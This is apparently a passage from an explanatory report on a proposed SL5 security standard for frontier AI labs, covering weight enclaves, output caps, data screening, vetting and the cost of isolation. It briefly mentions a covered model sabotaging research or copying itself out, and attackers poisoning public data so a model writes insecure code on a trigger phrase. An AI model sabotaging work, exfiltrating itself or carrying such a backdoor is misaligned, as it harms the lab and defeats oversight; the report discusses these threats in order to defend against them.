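| Rest of the SL5 network | Writing code, building prototypes, using lower-risk models and running experiments that covered models have designed | Unreviewed code may run on confined machines with few privileges |
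| Outside | Anything that needs the internet | The lab's ordinary rules |

Suppose a researcher believes that certain values inside a covered model indicate when it is about to give a false answer. On the SL5 network, she writes a program to measure those values and tries it on a less capable model. She then submits the program for testing. If it passes, an authorised person signs it, and the chips in the enclave check the signature before they run it.

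If the program crashes halfway through, she cannot open a session inside the enclave to investigate, so she has to correct the program outside and submit it again. Thiergart and colleagues set no target for how long testing and signing should take, although that time would largely determine how much research the enclave could support.

The same division applies when an AI system does the research. A covered model in the enclave designs the experiment, but the experiment runs on a confined machine elsewhere in the SL5 network. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights.

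Thiergart and colleagues also worry about a covered model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, and treat it as a kind of insider. They leave specific measures to a later version of the standard, though they expect many of the defences against states to help. Thiergart told her audience that no system could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people, and that strong containment could only buy time.

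### How outside data gets in

Classified sites check incoming files mainly for malware. At an AI lab, ordinary text can also do harm, because a model may learn from it or follow instructions in it. An attacker could plant documents on public websites to teach a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a particular phrase. A checksum would not detect this, because the publisher's original file already contains the attack.

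Thiergart and colleagues would have labs handle incoming material as follows:

1. All outside data goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the SL5 network.
2. Automated detectors examine it for attacks on AI systems as well as ordinary malware. They cover text, code, images, audio, video and structured data, whatever the lab plans to use them for.
3. Data that passes can move into the network. Data that fails, or that the detectors cannot process, goes into quarantine.
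4. People review either everything in quarantine or a sample large enough to show whether the detectors work.
5. Staff keep examples of the attacks they find, and record which version of the detector checked each piece of data so that they can scan it again when detectors improve.

The draft's overview implies that people review all incoming data, but the detailed rules require this only for quarantined material. Reviewing all training data would be impractical, and even the quarantined material could overwhelm a lab. If detectors wrongly flagged one document in a thousand from a collection of ten billion, people would have to review ten million documents. At one minute each, that would take one person about 93 years of full-time work.

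Sampling solves the staffing problem, but the lab must still decide what to do with the flagged documents that nobody reads. Throwing them all away is safest for training data, where losing one document in a thousand would hardly matter. Discarding would work less well for a software library that researchers need.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that detection is the weakest part of the design. They write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that labs need research breakthroughs. The staging area keeps unscreened data out of the network, but a well-disguised attack can pass the screening. If the lab has already trained a model on the data, rescanning it with a better detector helps only if the lab is willing to retrain the model.

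### The cap on what can leave

The draft's protection against theft depends much less on recognising an attack. It takes the idea of a hardware limit on output rate from RAND's SL4 and applies it to everything that leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit and leave each lab to set its own.

A lab can calculate the link's bandwidth limit by dividing the size of the weights by how long it wants to delay a thief. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the target is one year, or about 31.5 million seconds. The link may then carry about 0.5 megabits a second, far less than ordinary home broadband.

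At 4 bytes per token, the link still passes roughly 16,000 tokens a second. That is enough for the full output of about 320 copies of a model, if each writes 50 tokens a second. A lab automating its research might want many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the result. If nine-tenths of the tokens stayed inside, the same link would be enough for about 3,200 copies.

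The cap works only while the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. The table shows how the permitted rate falls if the model is smaller or the lab wants a longer delay.

| Weights | Target delay | Highest permitted rate | Text at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 1 year | 0.51 megabits a second | 16,000 tokens a second |
| 2 terabytes | 3 years | 0.17 megabits a second | 5,300 tokens a second |
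| 0.5 terabytes | 1 year | 0.13 megabits a second | 4,000 tokens a second |
| 0.14 terabytes (a 70-billion-parameter model) | 1 year | 0.04 megabits a second | 1,100 tokens a second |

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Engineers often shrink models by storing each weight less precisely, at some loss of quality. A thief who could do this inside the enclave might reduce the weights to a quarter of their size, and a cap set for the full version would then delay the theft by only three months. The ban on unsigned programs makes this harder, but a cautious lab would still base its cap on the smallest useful copy.

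Large outputs are also a problem. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers that researchers may want to study. A list of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each takes 20 kilobytes, so a link with the one-year cap could pass only about three lists a second. The design therefore puts this kind of research inside the enclave.

The assumed attacker is willing to spend years, which is harder to defend against. But the attacker has to share the link with legitimate traffic. If researchers normally use 90% of it and the attacker can take only the rest without attracting attention, a cap designed to make the theft take one year would make it take ten. The cap also has to work only while the model is worth stealing, and a model loses value as better ones appear.

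A thief who got the weights past the cap would still be inside the air-gapped SL5 network and would have to get them out of the building. The thief could carry them out on a drive, as happened in several known leaks from classified networks, so the cap adds to the controls on staff and removable media but cannot replace them.

Like RAND's limits, it does almost nothing to protect training methods. Many of these are outside the enclave, on the network where researchers write their code. In a report on protecting these methods, RAND warned that they can leak through conversations or a screen someone else can see.

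### Rules from the classified world

The draft requires every machine on the SL5 network to be in a "Red Zone", a space built to the ICD 705 rules for SCIFs. It allows windows only where safety codes require them, and bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing. A lab concerned only about theft of its weights could follow fewer of these rules than one also concerned about sabotage or the loss of its training methods.

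In places the draft is stricter than ordinary SCIF practice. Standard rules require cables to run in a hardened, alarmed conduit only if they carry unencrypted traffic. The draft would require this for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, encrypted or not. Cabinets for machines that process covered models would have to cut the power of stray radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold. In the appendix, Thiergart and colleagues ask whether labs need that much shielding.

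Two-person control also comes from classified work. Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals. A lab can enforce the approvals by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can use it alone. A split key is a stronger control than relying on a colleague to notice something wrong, but the second person still has to understand what they are approving.

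Accreditation changes most in the move to a private lab. Under the draft, the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, instead of a government official. That person's employer may be racing competitors and badly want the facility accredited. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. An outside auditor would be somewhat independent, though Microsoft paid the firm that assessed its escort system, and the assessment did not prevent the problem.

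### Chips that refuse their own server

Some of the requirements have no close counterpart in the older rules for secure rooms and staff. AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, normally sit in a server run by an ordinary processor, the host. Someone who takes control of the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect themselves from the host:

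1. Data reaches the accelerator in encrypted form.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory.
3. It decrypts the data, checks that the program has a valid signature and runs it.
4. It encrypts the results before letting the host read that memory again.

Accelerators would also encrypt the data they send each other and detect physical tampering. Current products do only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a secure area in the host's processor, and the commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks.

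Signatures on individual programs may not be enough. An intruder who controls the host might run several approved operations in an unusual order that leaks data, even if none of them would leak it alone. The accelerator could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or engineers could merge them into larger units and verify that these are safe in any combination. The second method does not need the chipmaker's help, but it makes the software harder to write. It is uncertain whether either method can work for the full variety of training and research tasks.

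Chipmakers have to include the hardware features before they finalise a design, and new features take years to develop. A lab cannot make Nvidia change its plans, so this lead time threatens the 2028 or 2029 target more directly than the building rules do, which a lab can hire a builder to meet.

### Private vetting in five levels

Government clearances would suit labs badly because they involve long waits and require citizenship. Thiergart argued that labs could not replace their many foreign staff, and that the strict compartments of classified programmes would reduce productivity too much. The task force therefore created five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which a lab would assign to jobs according to the access each job requires.

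| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | For ordinary corporate access: baseline checks, a non-disclosure agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | The same kinds of agreement as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel and acceptance of two-person approval |
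| SenL-5 | For custodians of the weights: special protocols, the closest monitoring and restrictions after they leave |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

A lab can ask the same questions as the government, but it can check the answers only against sources that private companies may lawfully use. An applicant with a clean credit record and friends who vouch for them could still be working for a foreign intelligence service, and the government might know this when the lab doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest that is feasible for the private sector. They leave open whether it is enough for SL5, or whether labs need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws.

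Privacy law may also restrict the monitoring. The draft mentions laws in California, where several frontier labs are based, and in Illinois. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how a lab should give equivalent scrutiny to people who have lived mostly abroad.

The escort rule may be the hardest to follow. SenL-5 staff must escort everyone else in a Red Zone at all times. Every terminal on the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, so the rule, read literally, applies to ordinary researchers at their desks. If one SenL-5 custodian could watch ten people, a lab with 500 researchers on site would need 50 custodians just as escorts. The lab could instead vet all 500 researchers at SenL-5, but that level is meant for a small group of custodians.

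### Long-distance links and distributed training

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can protect a long-distance network link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If no one can, the office in San Francisco might have to close or lose its connection, and researchers would have to work near the data centre, which few are likely to want.

The cap is also a problem for labs that want to train one model across several data centres. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, which can be about as large as the weights. Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly, and under the one-year cap, exchanging 2 terabytes once would take a year. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted drives.

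Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative possibility, training in which the sites exchange updates by drive once a day. Two terabytes a day averages about 185 megabits a second, more than 350 times the cap. But two enclaves would send 730 shipments a year, counting both directions. Los Alamos spent years reducing its removable media because drives were easy to lose or take. Encryption would protect the data on a lost drive only as long as nobody also obtained the key.

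### What labs have done

No frontier lab appears to have committed publicly to meeting the draft or reaching SL5 by a particular date. Anthropic seems to have done the most public work on isolation. In goals dated 5 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) was "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, but still planned to finish the first phase of its investigation. It thought powerful AI might arrive in that period.

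By August, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and run workloads in it to measure the loss of productivity. It focused on the systems that would take longest to adapt to air-gapped operation, and did not try to add physical security to match. It does not appear to have published the productivity figures, which would be some of the best evidence on whether the task force's design is practical. The company had also begun using some of the necessary controls in production, and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon.

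Anthropic's wider policy is more cautious. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company now thinks some safety commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's recommendation that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. That recommendation is for SL4, one level below the draft standard.

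Nevo had already argued that competition would discourage any one lab from investing heavily in security, and that labs would bear only part of the harm from a theft. He criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments for comparable models. Both companies may have changed their policies since. He proposed a government programme, under which security investment would no longer be entirely the labs' decision.

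RAND has published two less sweeping proposals. One, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), adapts 262 controls from the same NIST catalogue to stop organised criminals and insiders, and estimates that labs could introduce them in six to 12 months. Federal guidance is also in preparation, and NIST released *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a draft in July.

The other proposal keeps the SL5 target but covers only inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, fixed software and mathematical proofs that critical parts work as designed. RAND says engineers could build them today with proven technology, though the restrictions would suit national security and emergency work better than general use. Nevo also wanted pilot sites to begin with inference. A finished model needs few changes, so isolation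 disrupts inference much less than training. But a site with fixed software could not serve the main user the task force has in mind, a lab that uses its models to help build their successors.

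## How research at a frontier AI lab differs from research on a classified system

Classified computers mostly run software that changes slowly and AI models that someone else has finished. A frontier lab is still building its models, so its staff change code and weights every day. How much isolation would slow the lab depends on how much of this work involves the weights it wants to protect.

### What each kind of site runs

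Weapons scientists have good reason to keep a simulation code for years. They check its results against old nuclear tests that nobody can repeat, and they would have to redo much of this checking after a rewrite. Livermore ran its ARES code on Sierra and then on Sierra's successor, El Capitan. AI models such as o3 arrive complete, and scientists can keep using the same copy for a year.

Researchers at a frontier lab change their training programs every day and may run thousands of short experiments, mostly on small models. A researcher might try a different mixture of training data in the morning and drop the idea by evening because the model did no better. If a missing software package held up that experiment for a week, as can happen on an isolated network, the delay would last longer than the experiment itself.

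Some research also requires looking inside the model. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, researchers study its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Los Alamos scientists, by contrast, can do most of their work with o3's answers alone.

| | Weapons laboratory | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Main programs | Simulation codes that staff keep for years | Training code that changes daily |
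| AI models | Mostly finished models from outside | Models in training, with many intermediate copies |
| What researchers need from a model | Its answers | Its answers and, for some work, its weights and activations |
| Who receives the output | Cleared staff | Staff and paying customers |
| Effect of a late update | Missing features and unfixed bugs | Delay to the lab's main work |

A lab also sells access to the model whose weights it is trying to protect. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody yet has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model using only queries. A rival can also train a smaller imitation on a model's answers, a method called distillation. An air gap around the original weights does not prevent this if customers can still query the model.

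The two kinds of work may be becoming more alike. A diagram from LLNL (2026) shows o3 alongside the schedulers that start jobs on supercomputers, and includes a standard way of connecting models to software tools. Livermore seems to want AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) to run simulations, but the diagram does not show that any agent already does so on the classified network.

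### What NIST would carry over from supercomputing

NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, compares AI data centres with high-performance computing (HPC), or supercomputing. NIST started from its existing security guidance for supercomputers and looked for ways AI data centres differ. The draft covers all HPC, including open university machines, so it is only an indirect guide to classified systems.

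Both kinds of site have the same four zones. NIST did not go through its supercomputer controls one by one, so the middle column below is partly an inference from its description of the zones.

| Zone | What carries over | What changes in an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Access, where users and data enter | Checks on identity and permission | A gateway also handles requests from customers and their software |
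| Computing | Large jobs spread over many linked machines | Many more AI chips, and hardware failures every day or even every hour |
| Storage | Several tiers of fast and slow storage | Vast collections of text, images and video, often from outside |
| Management | Dedicated machines for administrators, with monitoring and logs | More to monitor, because users are more varied and models change often |

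Access controls need the most adaptation. A weapons laboratory can restrict the ways in to a login system and a transfer service, but an AI company earns its income from customers who query its models through the gateway. NIST recommends logging customers' queries and the model's answers to detect distillation. It also mentions limiting how fast data can pass in and out of some high-security sites, much as RAND proposed for protecting model weights.

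Training a large model can take weeks or months, so engineers regularly save checkpoints from which they can restart after a hardware failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The lab therefore has to guard many more copies than a site that runs one finished model. If staff suspect an intrusion, they also have to weigh the value of stopping the machines against the computing time they would lose.

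Supercomputing is a better guide than ordinary office IT to the limits of standard security tools at an AI lab. In *HPC Cybersecurity Best Practices*, Ryan Adamson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory taught users that performance matters more on supercomputers than in most businesses, and that standard business security tools suit supercomputers poorly. The think tank found a similar problem in AI training, where chips exchange so much data that ordinary monitoring may not keep up, and their internal networks have no convenient point for inspecting it.

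Occasional audits work less well at a frontier lab than on a classified system, because the lab may replace its models and data several times between, for example, yearly inspections. NIST wants automated logs of every point at which people or programs handle the data. Labs would also need to keep a history of each dataset from its arrival to its effect on a model's weights, which classified sites have no reason to do for ordinary simulation codes.

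NIST also counts AI agents as insiders, because they act on their own with access to the lab's systems. OpenAI has warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. NIST recommends that a person give final approval for critical steps, such as putting a new model into public use. People can probably keep up with these decisions, but approving every change an agent makes to the code would take far more reviewers.

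NIST says data centres sometimes need physical air gaps to keep training data untainted and comply with the law. It puts more emphasis on zero trust, in which the system checks every request because an intruder may already be inside. A lab can use zero trust without disconnecting anything, so it would interrupt research less than an air gap would. But it leaves outsiders a route to attack, and the lab has to get every check right.

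The draft leaves out buildings, staff and the operators' supply chains, which NIST plans to cover separately. These are large omissions when comparing AI labs with classified sites, where most known leaks involved people and removable media. Private companies can follow the guidance voluntarily. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), thinks the final version may be written into federal contracts, as earlier NIST guidance was.

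NIST held a two-day virtual workshop on the same subject that July to hear from government, industry and universities, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. The programme lists a talk by Lowell Wofford of AWS called "Can AI live in the Walled Garden? Comparing HPC and AI Security Patterns". No slides or recording appear to be public, so it is unclear how he answered the question in the title. Thiergart was due to present the SL5 draft, and her colleague Luis Cosio was due to present an adaptation of the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms.

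### How fast the labs are moving

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then started to climb.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a roughly fourfold increase in output. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the volume of code has grown faster than the useful work it does. This makes more work for reviewers, who have to read the code whether or not it is useful.

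Individual engineers can be much faster. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in a January 2026 post that he had submitted 22 code changes one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (reported in Fortune, 2026). He is hardly typical, because his job is to build that tool, but about 80 engineers working at his pace would produce 2,000 changes a day.

The Decoder reported that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. An isolated network would add approvals at the step where work is already held up.

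New models also come out often. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 in less than nine months, so a site that took six months to approve each model would have missed some versions. Labs do not appear to publish regular figures for how many AI agents they run at once, although such figures would help outsiders estimate how many changes an isolated network would have to handle.

All these figures come from companies that chose to release them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic's numbers may not apply to other labs.

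### Reviewing 2,000 changes a day

Suppose a lab makes 2,000 code changes a day and a person spends 10 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews take about 333 hours a day, so the lab needs about 42 reviewers who do nothing else for eight hours a day.

Now suppose only a tenth of the changes affect programs that read protected weights, and the lab applies the strict review only to those. The 200 changes take about 33 hours, so about four reviewers are enough. In general, the number of reviewers is

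*changes per day × share needing review × minutes per review ÷ 480*

where 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day.

| Share needing strict review | Changes a day | Reviewers at 10 minutes each | Reviewers at 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 42 | 250 |
| Half | 1,000 | 21 | 125 |
| One tenth | 200 | 4 | 25 |
| One hundredth | 20 | Less than 1 | 2 to 3 |

Ten minutes is probably too short to review code that could leak weights. Microsoft's escorts showed that a check does little good when the person doing it can't understand the script. But if the lab isolates only a tenth of the work, it can spend an hour reviewing each change in that tenth and still need fewer reviewers than if it spent ten minutes on every change.

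The difference matters more as AI writes more code. If the lab's output rose eightfold, to 16,000 changes a day, spending ten minutes reviewing each change would take 333 people, while reviewing a tenth of them would take 33.

However, AI agents can submit changes at night, and a lab that doesn't want those changes to wait until morning needs at least one reviewer on duty at all times, which takes about five employees. Reviewing everything would take 14 such posts, or 70 people, while reviewing a tenth would take two posts, or ten people. Isolating a still smaller share would save at most about five more people, because one post must always be staffed.

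The costs of vetting, secure offices and package transfers also depend on how many people and programs are inside the air gap. If only a few programs run there, most researchers may hardly notice it.

It is harder to say whether a tenth is realistic. A lab can keep the share small by writing a few stable programs to handle the weights and letting researchers change everything around them. The signed programs in the SL5 draft's weight enclave would encourage this. But the training code has to read and change the weights, and it is some of the code researchers most want to alter. They can try new versions on small, unprotected models first, although some problems appear only at full scale.

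The lab could also combine a week's changes and review them as one release. Reviewers would have fewer files to approve, but researchers would again have to wait for a weekly transfer.

### Ideas that remain outside the air gap

Even if a lab isolated its weights perfectly, a spy could still learn how to train a similar model. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights might include a new model design, a better way to choose training data, or a method for improving a model after its main training.

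These techniques are valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is like getting roughly three times as much from the same chips each year. A competitor who stole a year's worth of improvements and was able to use them all could save about two-thirds of the computing power.

Weights are much easier to confine than insights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size, whereas an insight can be a few lines of code. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

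A single training method may also exist as code on one person's laptop, in a colleague's design document, on a slide for senior managers, and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. The wider isolated network in the SL5 draft would help protect the files but not what staff remember.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. Most also apply to weights, but six apply only to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder, overhearing information or drawing it out of people, and recruiting former employees. The experts thought that even amateurs could use some of the methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

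Their main recommendation is to divide the work so that few people know a complete set of techniques. They propose five levels of protection, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as RAND's scale for weights:

- At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- The third adds formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats and a ban on personal devices for AI research.
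- At the fourth, the lab isolates its production networks, restricts travel and social media, and stops using AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.
- The fifth bans remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

The last rule would especially hinder AI research, because an improvement in training data may work only with a particular model design, and the person who could combine them might not have permission to know about both. Conversely, an internal AI assistant that can search the whole codebase may show a researcher material from a compartment they are not allowed to enter.

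A lab need not protect its weights and its insights equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab could choose level four for weights and level two for insights if it considered the weights a likelier target. Most staff could then work outside secure rooms, but the lab would be accepting that a capable spy could probably learn its methods.

How much this matters depends on the thief. Anyone with enough hardware can use stolen weights immediately, but each set contains only one model. Someone with stolen training methods still needs data, engineers and a lot of computing power, but can use the methods to train one model after another. A state with its own large AI programme could therefore gain more from the methods, while a criminal group would probably prefer the weights.

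### Whether isolation would cost more than theft

The two main worries about isolation are that researchers who wait for approvals will make slower progress than competitors who don't, and that the best of them can leave for a company with fewer restrictions. Dean Ball raised the second worry about a remote government project. If a lab had to use government clearances, rules that exclude non-citizens would shrink the pool of researchers further.

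Those who want stronger security answer that a thief could take work worth hundreds of millions of dollars without doing any of the research. Nevo and IAPS both expect companies to spend too little on preventing such theft, because the companies would bear only part of the harm. AI Frontiers compared developing very powerful AI without adequate security to handing it to America's adversaries "on a silver platter".

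Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong protection would be expensive, but disagreed over whether the benefit was worth the cost in a particular organisation. Experts from traditional cybersecurity were more likely than those from intelligence agencies to question advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals.

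Nevo said a "Manhattan Project" for AI would need SL5 only if the project was so important that it had to withstand even a top-priority operation by another state. Even then, he would confine the strictest rules to small groups working directly on frontier models. AI Frontiers first reported that he thought any such project would need SL5, then corrected the article.

A simple calculation shows why the size of those groups matters. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of a rival state's programme, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If isolation slows the lab by 20%, the lab loses 2.4 months of progress in a year. To offset that loss, isolation has to lower the chance of theft that year by 20 percentage points, since 20% of the 12-month lead is also 2.4 months.

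| Slowdown from isolation | Progress lost in a year | Cut in yearly theft risk needed with a 12-month lead | Cut needed with a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 months | 20 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 5 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

A lab that isolates a small part of its work and slows down by only 5% can justify the delay much more easily. A lab with a short lead has less to lose from theft and less reason to accept any delay. Labs may therefore resist isolation most when competition is closest.

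The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is the harm a stolen model might do to other people, which favours isolation. The sum also counts a theft of weights as erasing the lead, but the thief would still lack the methods for building the next model. Finally, the delay puts the lab behind every competitor, including domestic ones that would never have stolen anything, so a lab gains more from isolation if its rivals adopt it at the same time.

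Anthropic does not appear to have released its productivity measurements, and the risk of theft is even harder to estimate because most AI companies do not have to report security incidents. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no connection to a foreign government.
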